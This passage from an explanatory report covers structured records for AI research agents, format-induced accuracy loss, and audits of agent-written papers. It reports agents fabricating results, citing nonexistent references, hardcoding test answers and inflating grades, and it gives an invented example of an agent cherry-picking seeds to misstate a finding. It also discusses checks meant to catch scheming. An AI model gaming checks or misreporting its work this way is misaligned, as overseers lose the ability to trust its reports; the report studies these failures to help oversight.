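The four numbers in the brackets count the ways to get 10, 11, 12 and 13 heads in 13 tosses. Researchers usually require p to be below 0.05.

On 198 graduate-level science questions, Opus lost four points, with a split of 17 to 9 (p = 0.169). Pooling the two tests gives 27 to 12 (p = 0.024), but Fan acknowledges that this analysis was exploratory and chosen after the fact. On 500 math problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, the split was 41 to 40. Including these problems raises the pooled p to 0.17.

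Fan leaves these problems out of the main comparison as too hard. A low score limits how far accuracy can fall, but Opus still solved 28.8% of them in free form, or about 144, which leaves plenty of room for a loss. The AIME result poses the opposite problem for the hypothesis, because Opus scored 96.2% in free form. Fan advises developers that structured output is safe when a model scores above 90% without it, so if the AIME loss is real, it happened in a case Fan considers safe.

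The tests are too small to rule out a loss of a few points for Opus. When Fan turned on Opus's extended thinking, a form of hidden reasoning, its JSON score on AIME rose to 94.7%, and the remaining gap was not significant either.

### Valid records with wrong contents

The loss is much clearer in very small models. In *The Constraint Tax*, Jaideep Ray tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone or laptop, on simple arithmetic, logic and similar tasks. Ray compared a prompt that only requested JSON with constrained decoding that enforced a schema containing just an answer.

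With the filter, the share of replies that fitted the schema rose from 61.5% to 100%, while the share with a correct answer fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. Many of the correct answers produced without the filter were in broken JSON, so a program could have used almost as many correct answers either way (12.0% without the filter and 11.0% with it). But the share of valid but wrong replies rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. An overseer who retried every malformed reply would have caught many of the failures without the filter, but almost none with it.

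In another test, Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. Every entry was valid JSON with or without the filter, but the share that would have booked the right meeting fell from 91.5% to 48.0% when the filter was on. One request was for a 30-minute meeting, but the model entered 180 minutes, which the schema allowed because it only required the duration to be a whole number of at least one.

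Of the 104 wrong entries, 102 had only the duration wrong. If the filter had overloaded the model in general, errors would probably have appeared in the names, dates and topics too. A specific fault in how the model wrote numbers under the filter seems more likely, but Ray did not identify one.

Unlike some other small models, SmolLM2 1.7B became more accurate with the filter, because it had done so badly without it. Accuracy still fell from 39.0% to 23.7% for a larger model, Qwen2.5-3B. Ray does not claim that the loss shrinks steadily as models grow, and three billion parameters is tiny by current standards.

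Somewhat larger models can also give wrong answers in a valid format. In a test of tool calls in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a schema raised Qwen3-8B's share of valid calls from 84.5% to 100%, but its share of correct calls only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B already made valid calls every time without the schema, and adding it did not change their accuracy. Mistral also called a tool in more than half of the cases where none was appropriate.

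### Tests on newer models

Nguyen and colleagues test the capacity hypothesis more fairly because they made the same task harder. They gave ten open models the last-letter puzzle with four names and then with eight. In one condition, the models reasoned inside a JSON field. In the other, they reasoned freely and then wrote JSON in the same reply. The filter was on in both conditions.

Reasoning inside JSON lowered four models' scores more on the long puzzles than on the short ones. Qwen3-4B, for example, lost 2.9 points on the short puzzles and 14.3 on the long ones. The loss was smaller on the long puzzles for four other models, but most of these had scored so low in JSON on the short puzzles that they could hardly fall further. The largest model, Qwen3.5-27B, released in February 2026, lost 2.4 points on the short puzzles and 2.8 on the long ones, even though its free-reasoning score dropped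 from 95.7% to 83.9%. The pattern mostly fits the hypothesis, and the largest model seems to have had spare capacity.

The loss also appears outside math and puzzles. *Mind the Gap* (2026) uses matched prompts to compare formats on a task about editing text inside images. JSON answers scored about four points lower than free-form ones on average, but the gap was 8.7 points for GPT-4o and 1.0 for Claude. Markdown, a much lighter format, did about as well as free form.

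Models from 2026 can still lose many points when developers divide a task into stages. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) tests pipelines in which one stage hands its work to the next. On competition math, Gemma 4 12B lost 37 points, gpt-oss-20B lost 22.5 and Granite 4.1 8B lost 10. Their average loss was 23.2 points, compared with 33.8 for three older models. These figures combine the harm from splitting up the problem with the harm from any fixed format, so they are only indirect evidence about the effect of format.

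Frontier models also still make formatting mistakes. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026) tested models on problems from that year's International Linguistics Olympiad. The scoring program compared answers by position, so one missing line could cause all the correct answers after it to be marked wrong. After a second program cleaned up the layout, Claude Opus's score rose from 61.0 to 75.1 and GLM-5.2's from 30.5 to 45.0. These gains came from answers the models had already found but the scoring program had marked wrong.

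Nobody seems to have published a controlled comparison of free-form and structured reasoning for the strongest models released since mid-2026.

### Research near a model's limit

Research agents work on questions that nobody has answered, so some of their work will always be close to the limit of what they can do. If Fan is right, an agent would lose the most accuracy when it fills in a long record while still working out what a result means. Better models would not remove the problem, because people would give them harder research.

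It is plausible that a required format also reduces accuracy in research, but no experiment has tested this. The evidence comes from short questions with known answers, and the clearest losses are in small or old models. Even the idea that a format reduces accuracy more on harder work has mixed support, since Opus lost no accuracy on the hardest questions it attempted. A direct test would give agents the same open problems and require half the agents to complete a long record as they worked and the other half to complete it afterwards.

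Until someone runs that test, a developer can easily let the agent reason before it fills in the schema, keep the schema short, and flag every reply that reaches the token limit. Wrong entries in valid records are harder to guard against. Anyone who reads the meeting request can see that 180 minutes is wrong, but an overseer has no equally simple way to check an agent's entry for what its experiment implies.

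## What does a fully structured research record contain?

Letting an agent reason before it fills in a record avoids much of the format tax, but someone still has to decide what the record should contain. Earlier designs each covered part of what a record needs. A nanopublication holds one small claim, such as "mosquitoes transmit malaria", in machine-readable notation, along with where the claim came from and who created the entry. In an example from *Nanopublications* (2018), a reader can trace a recorded interaction back to a study in a 1985 paper. Because formal notation doesn't suit every claim, *Broadening the Scope of Nanopublications* (2013) proposed also allowing ordinary English sentences. W3C's *PROV-Overview* (2013) introduces PROV, a web standard for recording the people, activities and materials behind a piece of data. *Packaging research artefacts with RO-Crate* (Soiland-Reyes,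 Sefton and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to bundle a project's files into one package.

Each of these formats leaves out something an overseer needs. A nanopublication has no code to rerun. A PROV record shows what produced a number, but Rasheed and colleagues point out that it doesn't show why the number supports a claim, or whether the agent compared its method with a fair baseline. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) adds that RO-Crate produces an archive that an agent can't run, and that none of these formats preserves the decisions behind a result.

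### Four layers

Liu's team proposes the Agent-Native Research Artifact, a folder of linked text files that an agent can search, run and extend. Software would write a conventional paper from the folder whenever a person wanted one. The team argues that papers leave out failed attempts and the details others need to repeat the work. Experts had listed 8,921 requirements for reproducing 23 machine-learning papers, and a model judged that the papers fully specified only 45.4% of those requirements. This figure covers only the PDFs, so the published code may contain some of the missing details.

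The first layer contains the scientific reasoning. Each claim has an entry with a statement, the conditions under which it should hold, its current status, the experiments that support it and its falsification criteria (the results that would prove it wrong). In Liu and colleagues' record of their own project, one claim is that their software converts papers into the new format without losing information. They would reject this claim if models' accuracy at answering questions about the papers fell by more than 5%. Without a threshold like this, a researcher could say that almost any conversion preserved the information. The layer also holds a plan for each experiment, with the setup, procedure, metrics and expected direction of the result, but not the actual result.

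The second layer contains the code and settings. If the contribution is an algorithm, this layer needs only the core code, because an agent can recreate the routine parts. If the contribution is a large system, the layer holds all the code and an index linking each file to the part of the research it implements. Every setting comes with a reason and a range worth searching. Another file specifies the software versions, hardware and random seeds.

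The third layer is a tree of the research history. Each point in the tree is a question, a decision, an experiment, a dead end or a pivot (a change of direction). A decision includes the alternatives, and a dead end includes the original hypothesis, how it failed and the lesson. For example, an AI suggested that deleting routine code from the team's records would help agents answer questions about failed approaches. Accuracy was expected to recover to about 80%, but it stayed at 57.5%. The recorded lesson is that even 200 extra lines of text can make agents miss the relevant history. Adding more fields to a template may cause the same problem.

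The fourth layer holds the raw results, including exact tables, training curves and logs. Each claim points to an experiment plan, which points to the results.

A program checks that the required fields are present and that every link leads somewhere. It also requires at least eight points in the tree, including one decision and one dead end. Requiring a dead end seems risky, because an agent whose project went straight to its answer would have a reason to invent one. The instructions for the conversion software forbid invented results, but a program that counts entries can't detect an invented dead end.

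The format may also cause errors because its writing style removes hedges to save space. He, Liu and Chen (2026), in *From Prose to Properties*, found that the conversion software had turned two hedged claims into strict ones that the evidence contradicted.

### Filling in the record

Few researchers would maintain all these files by hand, so Liu and colleagues wrote a set of instructions for coding agents, called the Live Research Manager. It stays in the background while the researcher and the agent work. At the end of each session, the agent reviews the conversation, code changes and outputs, picks out the important events and sorts them into decisions, experiments, dead ends, pivots, claims, practical tricks and observations. This resembles two-pass generation because the agent organizes the record after the session's work is done.

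Each entry has a tag that shows whether it is the researcher's own idea, an AI suggestion, an action the AI carried out, or an AI suggestion that the researcher revised. An AI suggestion keeps its tag until the researcher explicitly confirms it.

Observations that nobody can classify yet go into a holding area. Suppose an agent notices that training becomes unstable with large batches, but doesn't know whether the method or a bug is responsible. If it had to file this at once as a claim or a dead end, it would record a conclusion that nobody had reached, and later sessions might build on it.

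The manager moves an observation into the main record when it finds a sign that the matter is settled. The researcher may have endorsed the observation or commented on an experiment that resolved it, or later work may depend on it. The manager also treats an observation as settled if the conversation has moved on for five turns and no question remains open. When two observations conflict, it keeps both and asks the researcher to decide. The team's own record contained 16 claims and 94 observations that had not yet been moved into the main record.

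A change of topic is weak evidence that a point is settled, because people also change topic when they forget something. More importantly, the design assumes that a researcher takes part in the conversation. In a 16-hour run like Arcadia's, the agents would often have nobody to endorse an observation or confirm a suggestion. An agent could still settle an observation by building on it, but this would be circular.

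### Hiding the results from a checker

The results have their own layer so that an overseer can withhold them from an agent checking the work. The agent would receive the code and a description of the method, run a smaller version of the experiment, and report whether method A still beats method B. If it could see the published numbers, it might copy them instead of running the experiment.

An overseer who withholds the results layer would also have to hide results that appear elsewhere in the record. In the record that Liu and colleagues kept of their project, the summary file that agents read first contains headline results, and the research tree contains exact figures. The team has not yet built detailed access controls for the tree or a sandbox for running untrusted code.

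### Matching evidence to claims

*ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) starts from the sentences in a paper rather than the history of a project. Its standard, Chain-of-Evidence, specifies the evidence needed for each of four types of claim.

| Type of claim | Example | Required evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | Smith and colleagues showed X | The work exists, and its content fits the description |
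| Numerical | The method scores 87.3% | A recorded output contains the number |
| Methodological | The network has three layers | The code matches the description |
| Conclusion | The method beats the baseline by 5% | The conclusion follows from supported claims about numbers or methods |

ScientistOne is a research agent that Meng's team at Google built around this standard. Before it writes a paper, it drafts a summary in which every factual claim has a tag pointing to its source, such as a line in a log. A program checks that the sources exist and the scores match. A model then looks for problems that need judgment, such as overclaims, missing comparisons and unfair baselines. The agent revises the summary until it passes or stops improving, then turns it into a paper. It checks the claims again, because rewording can introduce errors. It then removes the tags, so someone who has only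 the finished paper can't trace the claims to their sources.

An overseer can also apply the standard to papers from other agents. Meng and colleagues reran the code behind a paper by the second version of The AI Scientist, which reported a score of 25.39. The solution the system submitted scored 22.79. The higher score was a real result from an ablation, an experiment in which the system had changed one component to measure its effect. Like most of the unsupported numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found, it came from a different run. A numerical claim therefore has to cite the run that the sentence describes, since a matching number elsewhere in the log is weak evidence for the claim.

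Vague claims are harder to check. ScientistOne's papers sometimes included phrases such as "near-optimal", which its claim checker did not fully catch because they contain no number to compare with a log. The standard also covers only what a paper claims, so it doesn't require an account of experiments the paper leaves out.

### Turning a claim into a test

ARATest, which He and colleagues designed, turns a claim into a test that a program can run. It adapts a software engineering technique in which a programmer states a property that should always hold, and a program tries many inputs to find one that breaks it. For example, the property might be that reversing a list twice restores the original.

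ARATest adds two fields to a claim in an Agent-Native Research Artifact. The "kind" field selects a general form, such as "A exceeds B on every named dataset". The "domain" field specifies what A and B are, which cases the claim covers and how to handle rounding. A model may propose these entries, but fixed code computes the verdict, so the same entries and evidence always give the same verdict.

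One example concerns LCA distance, a measure that supposedly predicts how well image classifiers handle unfamiliar pictures. The claim is that it predicts this better than ordinary accuracy does on four named datasets, and the reported correlations support this. On a fifth dataset, ImageNet-v2, ordinary accuracy does much better, with a correlation of 0.980 against 0.582. A test that covered every row of the table would reject the claim, even though the claim explicitly excludes ImageNet-v2. ARATest reports that the claim holds for the four named datasets and notes that it does not extend to ImageNet-v2.

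A test can also be inconclusive. Suppose a paper reports scores of 79.1 and 57.3 and claims a gain of 21.8 points. Rounding could have shifted each score by up to 0.05, so the true gain could be anywhere from 21.7 to 21.9. But a gain that rounds to 21.8 must be between 21.75 and 21.85. The published scores are consistent with the claim but too coarse to confirm it.

Some claims require a certain number of successes rather than success every time. Suppose a claim covers n cases and requires at least k successes. If T cases pass and F cases fail, the verdict is

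- holds, if T ≥ k
- violated, if n − F < k
- inconclusive, otherwise

The claim is violated when there would be too few successes even if every undecided case passed. ARATest returns no verdict if any of the n cases is missing, so an agent can't pass by leaving out the failures.

ARATest can also have an agent rerun a paper's code with new random seeds. The test has to measure the quantity the claim is about. In one test, the claim was that a statistical method's average rejection rate lay between 0.13 and 0.23. One seed gave 0.235, but the average over three seeds was 0.2075, so the claim held. If a rerun contradicts a claim, ARATest treats the result as feedback rather than a refutation, because the agent may have changed something other than the seed.

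The verdict still depends on whether the two new fields express the claim faithfully. He and colleagues warn that an author could word the fields so that they exclude difficult cases. They want research agents to fill in the fields when first stating a claim, but the released recording software doesn't do this yet.

### Twelve seeds

The following example is invented. An agent trains a new method and a baseline with the same 12 random seeds and measures the difference in accuracy each time. It picks the three seeds with the largest gains and writes:

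> Across random seeds, our method consistently beats the baseline by 5 points.

The table shows a simplified record of the same work, which combines fields from the Agent-Native Research Artifact with an ARATest test.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Statement | The method consistently beats the baseline by 5 points |
| Conditions | Seeds 2, 5 and 9 |
| Falsification criterion | The method loses on any seed that the claim covers |
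| Experiment plan | Train both methods with seeds 1 to 12 and compare their accuracy |
| Raw results (gain in points, seeds 1 to 12) | −0.8, **5.0**, 0.4, −1.5, **5.6**, 2.1, −1.7, 0.9, **4.4**, −0.3, 1.5, −1.2 |
| Test | The method is more accurate than the baseline on every seed that the claim covers |
| Verdict | Holds (3 of 3) |

The three selected gains average exactly 5 points, and the test passes because the agent limited the claim to those seeds. The selection is still visible in the record, because the experiment plan lists 12 seeds and the conditions list only three. A program could find this mismatch by comparing the two lists, but someone who read only the sentence would have no reason to suspect that nine other runs existed.

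An agent could rewrite the plan to list only three seeds and delete the other results, and the record would still be consistent. The list of seeds should therefore come from a log that the agent can't edit.

With all 12 seeds, the average gain is 1.2 points (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 2.8), so the method may not help at all. Even if it made no difference, picking the best three of 12 seeds would produce an apparent average gain of about 3 points, given this much variation between seeds.

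The word "consistently" needs a definition before a program can test it. Suppose the designer requires the method to win on at least 10 of the 12 seeds. The method lost on five and won on only seven, so the claim is violated. If the agent supplied only three results of its choosing, ARATest would return no verdict.

Chain-of-Evidence might not catch the problem, because the 5-point figure matches the average of three real runs and "consistently" is as vague as "near-optimal". Rerunning the code with seeds 2, 5 and 9 would seem to confirm the claim, though new seeds would probably show a smaller gain.

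Suppose the method really does win by about 5 points on all 12 seeds, but the baseline is outdated and few researchers still use it. A newer method would have beaten both. Every field could still be complete and correct, every link could work, and the test would pass. A designer could add a field for why the agent chose this baseline, but the agent could truthfully answer that earlier papers had used it.

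The designers of these systems have tried to deal with weak baselines. ARATest can compare a method with every baseline on a list, but someone has to include the strong ones. Liu and colleagues have a reviewing agent rate whether the baselines are adequate, but the agent isn't allowed to consult outside sources. It could detect that a baseline in the record was poorly tuned, but it would need prior information about a newer method to detect that the method was missing.

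## Do structured records help a checker find errors?

Agent-Native Research Artifact, ARATest and ScientistOne each test whether their methods make research easier to check. In three tests, Liu and colleagues had AI agents answer questions from their four-layer record, reproduce experiments from it, and find errors planted in it. The agents did well, but in the first two tests the record gave them information that the comparison agents lacked.

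### Answering questions

The team used two benchmarks. PaperBench has 23 machine-learning papers, each with a detailed, expert-written list of what an agent must do to reproduce it. RE-Bench has seven open-ended engineering tasks, most of which come with logs of earlier attempts by AI agents. The team prepared 15 questions on each paper or task, 450 in all. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered every question once from the structured record and once from conventional materials, in a fresh session each time, and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers.

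For PaperBench, the conventional materials were the paper and, in 15 of the 23 cases, the authors' code. RE-Bench tasks have no papers, so a model wrote a paper about each official solution.

Agents scored 93.7% with the record and 72.4% with the conventional materials. The gap varied greatly by type of question:

| Type of question | Number | Structured record | Paper and code |
|---|---|---|---|
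| Facts in a PaperBench paper | 230 | 96.7% | 89.8% |
| Facts about a RE-Bench task | 70 | 92.1% | 51.4% |
| Detailed settings (PaperBench) | 115 | 92.6% | 67.8% |
| Failed attempts (RE-Bench) | 35 | 81.4% | 15.7% |

Much of the overall gain probably comes from extra information in the records. Liu and colleagues compiled the PaperBench records from the papers, the code and the experts' lists, which include settings that the papers omit. They compiled the RE-Bench records partly from the logs of earlier attempts. The comparison agents received neither the lists nor the logs, so they could hardly have answered most questions about failed attempts, however well their materials were organized.

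The first row comes closest to isolating the effect of structure, because the answers to its questions were in the paper. The record raised the score by 6.9 points, and agents used 12% fewer tokens because an index pointed them to the right file. The gain is useful, since agents lost only about a third as many marks with the record. But these questions make up half of the test and account for only about a sixth of the overall improvement. Even this comparison doesn't fully isolate structure, because an expert's list may repeat a fact that is hard to find in the paper.

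Agents with the record were no more likely to make up answers than agents without it. When a question had no answer in the materials, they declined to answer 92.3% of the time, compared with 86.5% for the others. There were only 26 such questions, so the difference is one or two questions.

### Reproducing experiments

For the reproduction test, the team chose 15 of the PaperBench papers and set ten tasks for each. One agent worked from the record alone and another from the paper and its code. A model that did not know which materials an agent had used graded the work against 1,743 requirements from the experts' lists. Agents scored 64.4% with the record and 57.4% without it, with harder tasks counting for more. The advantage grew from 4.9 points on easy tasks to 8.5 on hard ones.

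The extra information is a bigger problem here because the experts' lists went into the record and also served as the marking scheme. An agent with the record may have known more of the details that would earn marks. The team could have separated the effect of the record's structure from that of the extra information by giving the comparison agents the same lists as ordinary text.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than Liu and colleagues report. They write that scores were higher with the record on eight papers, tied on five and lower on two, with p = 0.028. But in their table of results by paper, the comparison agent scored higher on five of the 15, by 1.9 to 10.7 points. For one of these five, the text gives a gain of 6.1 points with the record, but the table shows a loss of 5.8. The unweighted average score in the table is 61.6% with the record and 56.0% without it, and the same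 statistical test on the table's scores gives a p of about 0.12.

Some of the wins may have little to do with structure. In one case, the original code used the software library JAX and needed 30.8 GB of graphics memory. The agent with the record rewrote the method in another library, used only 1.8 GB and trained 17 models. The other agent struggled with the original code and made only three training attempts before its budget ran out. It might have done better without that code.

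Agents also made up results in two runs with the paper and code and in one run with the record. In that last run, the agent reported identical accuracy for every configuration it claimed to have tested. Three cases are too few to show whether a record discourages fabrication.

The experiment also did not test blind checking, which is the reason for keeping results in a separate layer. The task descriptions hid the expected numbers, but the agents' materials included either the record's results layer or the published paper.

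### Finding planted errors

The audit is the most direct of the three tests. The team planted five errors in each of 23 records and gave the records to an auditor, a Claude agent with instructions to look for unsupported claims and other weaknesses. It found 95 of the 115 errors:

| Planted error | Found |
|---|---|
| A claim cites an experiment that does not exist | 23 of 23 |
| A claim recommends an approach that the history lists as a dead end | 23 of 23 |
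| A claim turns a narrow result into a universal one | 23 of 23 |
| A claim has no falsification criteria | 21 of 23 |
| An experiment points to a claim that does not exist (an "orphan") | 5 of 23 |

Three of these errors are either a missing field or a link that leads nowhere. A simple program can find them all without understanding the research, so it is a little surprising that the auditor missed 20 of the 69. It worked through the record one claim at a time and never listed the orphans, which are experiments that belong to no claim. Liu and colleagues suggest using an ordinary program to find them. They are worth finding because the agent may have chosen to leave out their results, as with the nine unused seeds in the invented example.

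The other two types of error require some reading to detect, and the auditor found all 46 instances. These were fairly easy examples, though. The team created each overclaim by inserting a stock universal statement and leaving the original evidence and falsification criteria beside it. An agent that overclaims on its own would probably word the claim, evidence and criteria consistently.

The scoring was also generous, because the auditor received credit for any finding about the altered claim, even if it objected to something other than the alteration, and lost nothing for objecting to sound claims. The team did not plant the same errors in ordinary papers, so the test shows that a model can audit a structured record but not that the structure helped.

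The auditor's grades were much less reliable than its findings. In 17 of the 23 records, it rounded the average score up just enough to reach the threshold for acceptance, although every record contained five planted errors. It labeled 22 of the 23 recommendations of a dead end as critical, but gave those records 3 or 4 out of 5 on the relevant scale instead of the 1 or 2 that the instructions called for. An overseer who read only the grade would have accepted most of the faulty records. Liu and colleagues recommend having models list problems and using a fixed rule to turn the list into a grade.

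### Fixed code against AI judges

ARATest already uses fixed code for its verdicts. The trial by He and colleagues covered 243 claims in 33 records, most of them compiled from the PaperBench papers. An agent turned each claim into a test where it could, and an AI reviewer rejected tests that changed the claim's meaning. Only 54 claims got a faithful test linked to evidence. ARATest found that the evidence supported 32 of these claims and contradicted eight, and it could not decide the other 14.

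Most of the remaining 189 claims needed a different kind of check or were unclear. The team also designed its catalog of tests around these 243 claims, so ARATest may cover an even smaller share of claims in new papers.

Two of the eight contradictions were errors in published papers, and the papers' authors confirmed both. One paper stated that its method trained 8.4 times as fast as a rival, but the training times in its table give a ratio of 8.66. A reader could easily miss this, because 8.4 isn't in the table and noticing the error requires dividing one training time by the other. The mismatch in the reproduction results on the Agent-Native Research Artifact is of the same kind. Fixed code is well suited to finding such errors, though the two confirmed errors do not overturn the papers' main conclusions.

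Two more contradictions were smaller mismatches in the original sources, but the other four came from the records. In one, the conversion software had swapped the headings for average and final accuracy, and the record still passed its format check. Two others came from the hedged claims that the software had rewritten as strict ones. An overseer who finds a contradiction in a converted record therefore has to check the original paper before blaming its authors.

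He and colleagues also compared ARATest with AI judges. They altered numbers in result tables from two papers to make the papers' claims false, producing 553 faulty versions. They gave the same evidence to ARATest and to two judges that used OpenAI's gpt-6-luna model, one with a calculator and one without.

| | ARATest | AI judge | AI judge with calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 553 of 553 | 342 of 553 | 319 of 553 |
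| False alarms on sound claims | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Average time per check | 1.7 seconds | 15.1 seconds | 16.8 seconds |

The judges were better at rejecting false claims than the top row suggests. A judge received credit only if it identified a comparison that the team had altered. In 127 of the 211 cases that the judge without a calculator missed, it correctly rejected the claim because of a different failed comparison. That would have been enough for an overseer who only wanted to know whether to trust the claim.

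The calculator had little chance to help because the judge called it in only 44 of 504 distinct cases, and in 37 of those the reply hit a length limit and stopped. Without a calculator, the judge gave the same verdict on all five attempts in only 396 of the 504 cases, while ARATest always gives the same verdict on the same evidence.

This experiment shows what an overseer can gain by running fixed code on structured evidence, once someone has translated the claim correctly. It does not compare a record with prose, because all three methods received the evidence in structured form. The translation is also prone to error. When the agent had only a basic set of tests to choose from, the reviewer accepted 18 of its 24 translations. An author could also game the translation, much as GPT-4o improved its NeurIPS checklist scores without changing the paper.

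Rerunning the research can reveal problems that don't appear in any record of the original results. On one project, a rerun showed that the setting stated in the paper differed from the one in its released code, and that the difference changed a key rate by about four percentage points. ARATest left the verdict inconclusive because the rule the team had fixed in advance gave no way to decide whether a change of that size mattered.

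However, reruns are hard to automate. In a campaign that agents ran without human review, only seven of 60 scheduled runs produced complete reports. Most of the others failed, were cancelled, or were still unfinished when the campaign ended. On the project with the most completed runs, the agents often reused a random seed or data order that was already in the record, so those reruns added little new evidence.

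### The ScientistOne audit

Meng and colleagues audited 15 finished papers from each of five research agents, including their own ScientistOne, on five problems in computer systems. They reran each submitted solution to see whether it achieved the reported score, and looked up every reference. AI judges compared each paper's method section with the code and looked for solutions that broke the rules of the task, for example by hardcoding answers to known test cases.

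The other four agents each did badly on at least one check. The worst had only 42% of its papers pass the score check, and in another comparison 21% of references did not exist. The share of papers whose method section matched the code ranged from 20% to 80%. ScientistOne had no invented references among 337, passed the score check on all 12 papers that counted for that check, and described its code correctly in 14 of 15 papers.

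This is probably the best evidence that an agent can produce more trustworthy papers if it has to link each claim to a source as it writes. But the team designed ScientistOne and the audit around the same standard, so ScientistOne had an advantage. Among other differences from the other agents, it also reads up to 100 full papers on a topic, discards solutions that appear to break the rules, and revises its draft after checking it. The comparison therefore doesn't measure how much the links contributed. The sample is also small, and passing 12 out of 12 is compatible with a true failure rate of about one in five.

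The audit also leaves out much of what an overseer needs to know. It can show that a reference exists and a score is reproducible, but not that the reference is relevant or that the agent compared its method with a strong baseline.

AI models did the reading in all of these experiments and nearly all of the grading. The only human review of any finding in the ARATest study came from the two papers' authors, who confirmed the errors ARATest had found. People might benefit less than agents from a folder of linked files because it is tedious to read, or more because they can't search thousands of log entries as quickly.

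### Errors that many papers share

A record helps an overseer check one piece of research at a time, but important decisions usually depend on many pieces. Bowkis and colleagues consider a developer who uses AI agents to study whether the next AI model is safe. The developer has to combine the agents' papers into one estimate of the probability that the new model is scheming, which means pursuing a hidden objective. Even if every paper is sound and reports its uncertainty honestly, the estimate can be badly wrong if the papers depend on the same mistaken assumption.

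An invented example shows how large the mistake can be. Suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is scheming. Agents then produce ten papers, each reporting a test that the model passed. A safe model would always pass. A scheming model would pass each test half the time if an assumption behind all ten tests is correct, and every time if the assumption is wrong. The developer thinks the assumption is 80% likely to be correct.

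If the developer forgets about the shared assumption, the probability that the model is scheming appears to be

0.5¹⁰ / (1 + 0.5¹⁰) ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%

But a scheming model could also have passed because the assumption was wrong. Its probability of passing all ten tests is

0.8 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.2 ≈ 0.201

and the correct probability that the model is scheming is

0.201 / (1 + 0.201) ≈ 0.167, or about 17%

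More papers of the same kind would barely change this figure, because none of them would test the assumption. Even if a checker confirmed every number in all ten papers, the developer's estimate would still be more than 100 times too low.

Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse with AI agents than with human researchers. Copies of one model share weights and training, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. They also produce many more papers, which makes it harder to notice what the papers have in common. Human reviewers add their own shared biases. The developer could ask an agent to select a few key papers, but would then have to trust its judgment about which ones mattered.

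Scientists have often recovered from shared mistakes. Many 19th-century physicists believed that light traveled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and a better theory persuaded them otherwise. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research on very capable AI cannot rely on this kind of correction, because the developer may release a dangerous model before anyone discovers the error.

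One reader of the paper replied that overseers know AI-generated research contains errors and will give it less weight, so a million AI papers might persuade them only as much as a few thousand human ones. On this view, the main harm is wasted work rather than false confidence.

This seems right about how people would treat a single paper, but discounting each paper does not solve the problem. Suppose the developer in the example cautiously assumes that a scheming model would pass each test 90% of the time. After ten papers, the estimate is about 26%, which is too high. After 100 papers, it falls to about 0.003%, while the correct figure is still about 17%. The developer has to work out what the papers have in common, and can't do that through a general distrust of AI research.

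Another reader, who works on testing physical AI systems, thought the paper exaggerates how much depends on judgment. Engineers can list the situations that matter, measure how many of them the tests covered, and keep looking for ones they missed. This would turn part of a vague judgment about safety into something a program can check. The reader accepted that it would not fix the problem of combining related evidence.

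A third reply strengthened the original argument. Before the 2008 financial crisis, analysts estimated the risk of mortgage investments from a period when house prices had only risen. Their models fitted that evidence well, and combining the results more carefully would not have helped, because the evidence came from the wrong conditions.

A structured record could help a checker trace shared assumptions that people already know about. If every record listed its datasets, models and methods, a program could find all the papers that relied on a faulty dataset. One researcher in the same discussion has built prototypes of a similar interface, which shows the hypothesis and the promised work, lets the user rerun the experiment with one click, and lists the assumptions and data that different projects share. The researcher has not yet found a version useful enough to replace an ordinary way of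 working with agents. This is only one person's experience, but it comes from a human overseer.

A structured record cannot list an assumption that nobody has noticed. Bowkis and colleagues point out that splitting research into small claims still leaves some questions that need judgment, such as how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to the model the developer wants to release. Someone then has to combine the answers, and existing methods for supervising AI through smaller questions mostly rely on this step being easy.

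### Judging which research is better

Liu and colleagues want programs and AI agents to check a record's links, evidence and code before a person sees it. Human reviewers would then decide whether the work is new, matters and asks the right question. This division of labor is sensible, but a few agents can produce hundreds of results in a day, so overseers will be tempted to leave the human decisions to models as well.

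Models do not yet seem good at judging research proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The experienced researchers scored the proposals, then discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The benchmark kept only the judgments in which they reported strong confidence, which left 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with these judgments 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time.

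That is about 55 of the 92 pairs. Random guessing would do at least as well about 4% of the time, so Fable 5 probably did better than guessing, though not by much.

The researchers' preferences may also be wrong. They disagreed fairly often, even about pairs they felt confident about, and nobody knows which proposals would have led to the best research. A reader of *TASTE* objected that neither side had a fair chance, since the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web. More time might raise both scores, but overseers with hundreds of results to read would also have little time.

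There is little other evidence on this question. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *SoundnessBench* that benchmarks rarely test whether models can judge the method behind a research idea before anyone spends time and computing power on it. Their benchmark has 1,099 proposals, but it uses reviewers' scores for soundness, a narrower quality than overall promise.

The way an overseer asks a question can also change a model's answer. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compares models' judgments of AI-generated hypotheses with those of human scientists. The 2025 models it tested often changed their verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of two hypotheses, or asked whether one was worse instead of whether the other was better. An overseer can detect this by asking in both orders and setting aside the pairs where the answers conflict, but a model that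 gives the same answer both ways may still be wrong.

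## Does fixing the plan in advance reduce discovery in human science?

A template that fixes a study's plan before the study begins seems more likely to hinder discovery than a structured record of research already done, because researchers who must follow a plan may ignore anything they did not anticipate. Psychologists and economists have argued about this for years and have compared hundreds of papers written with and without fixed plans.

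### Preregistration and Registered Reports

A preregistration is a time-stamped plan that a researcher writes before collecting or analyzing the data and cannot edit afterwards. *Study preregistration* (2026) traces much of the interest in preregistration to experiments by the psychologist Daryl Bem that appeared to show that people can see into the future. Critics suspected that the results came from selecting data and trying many analyses, and they pointed out that much of mainstream psychology used similar methods.

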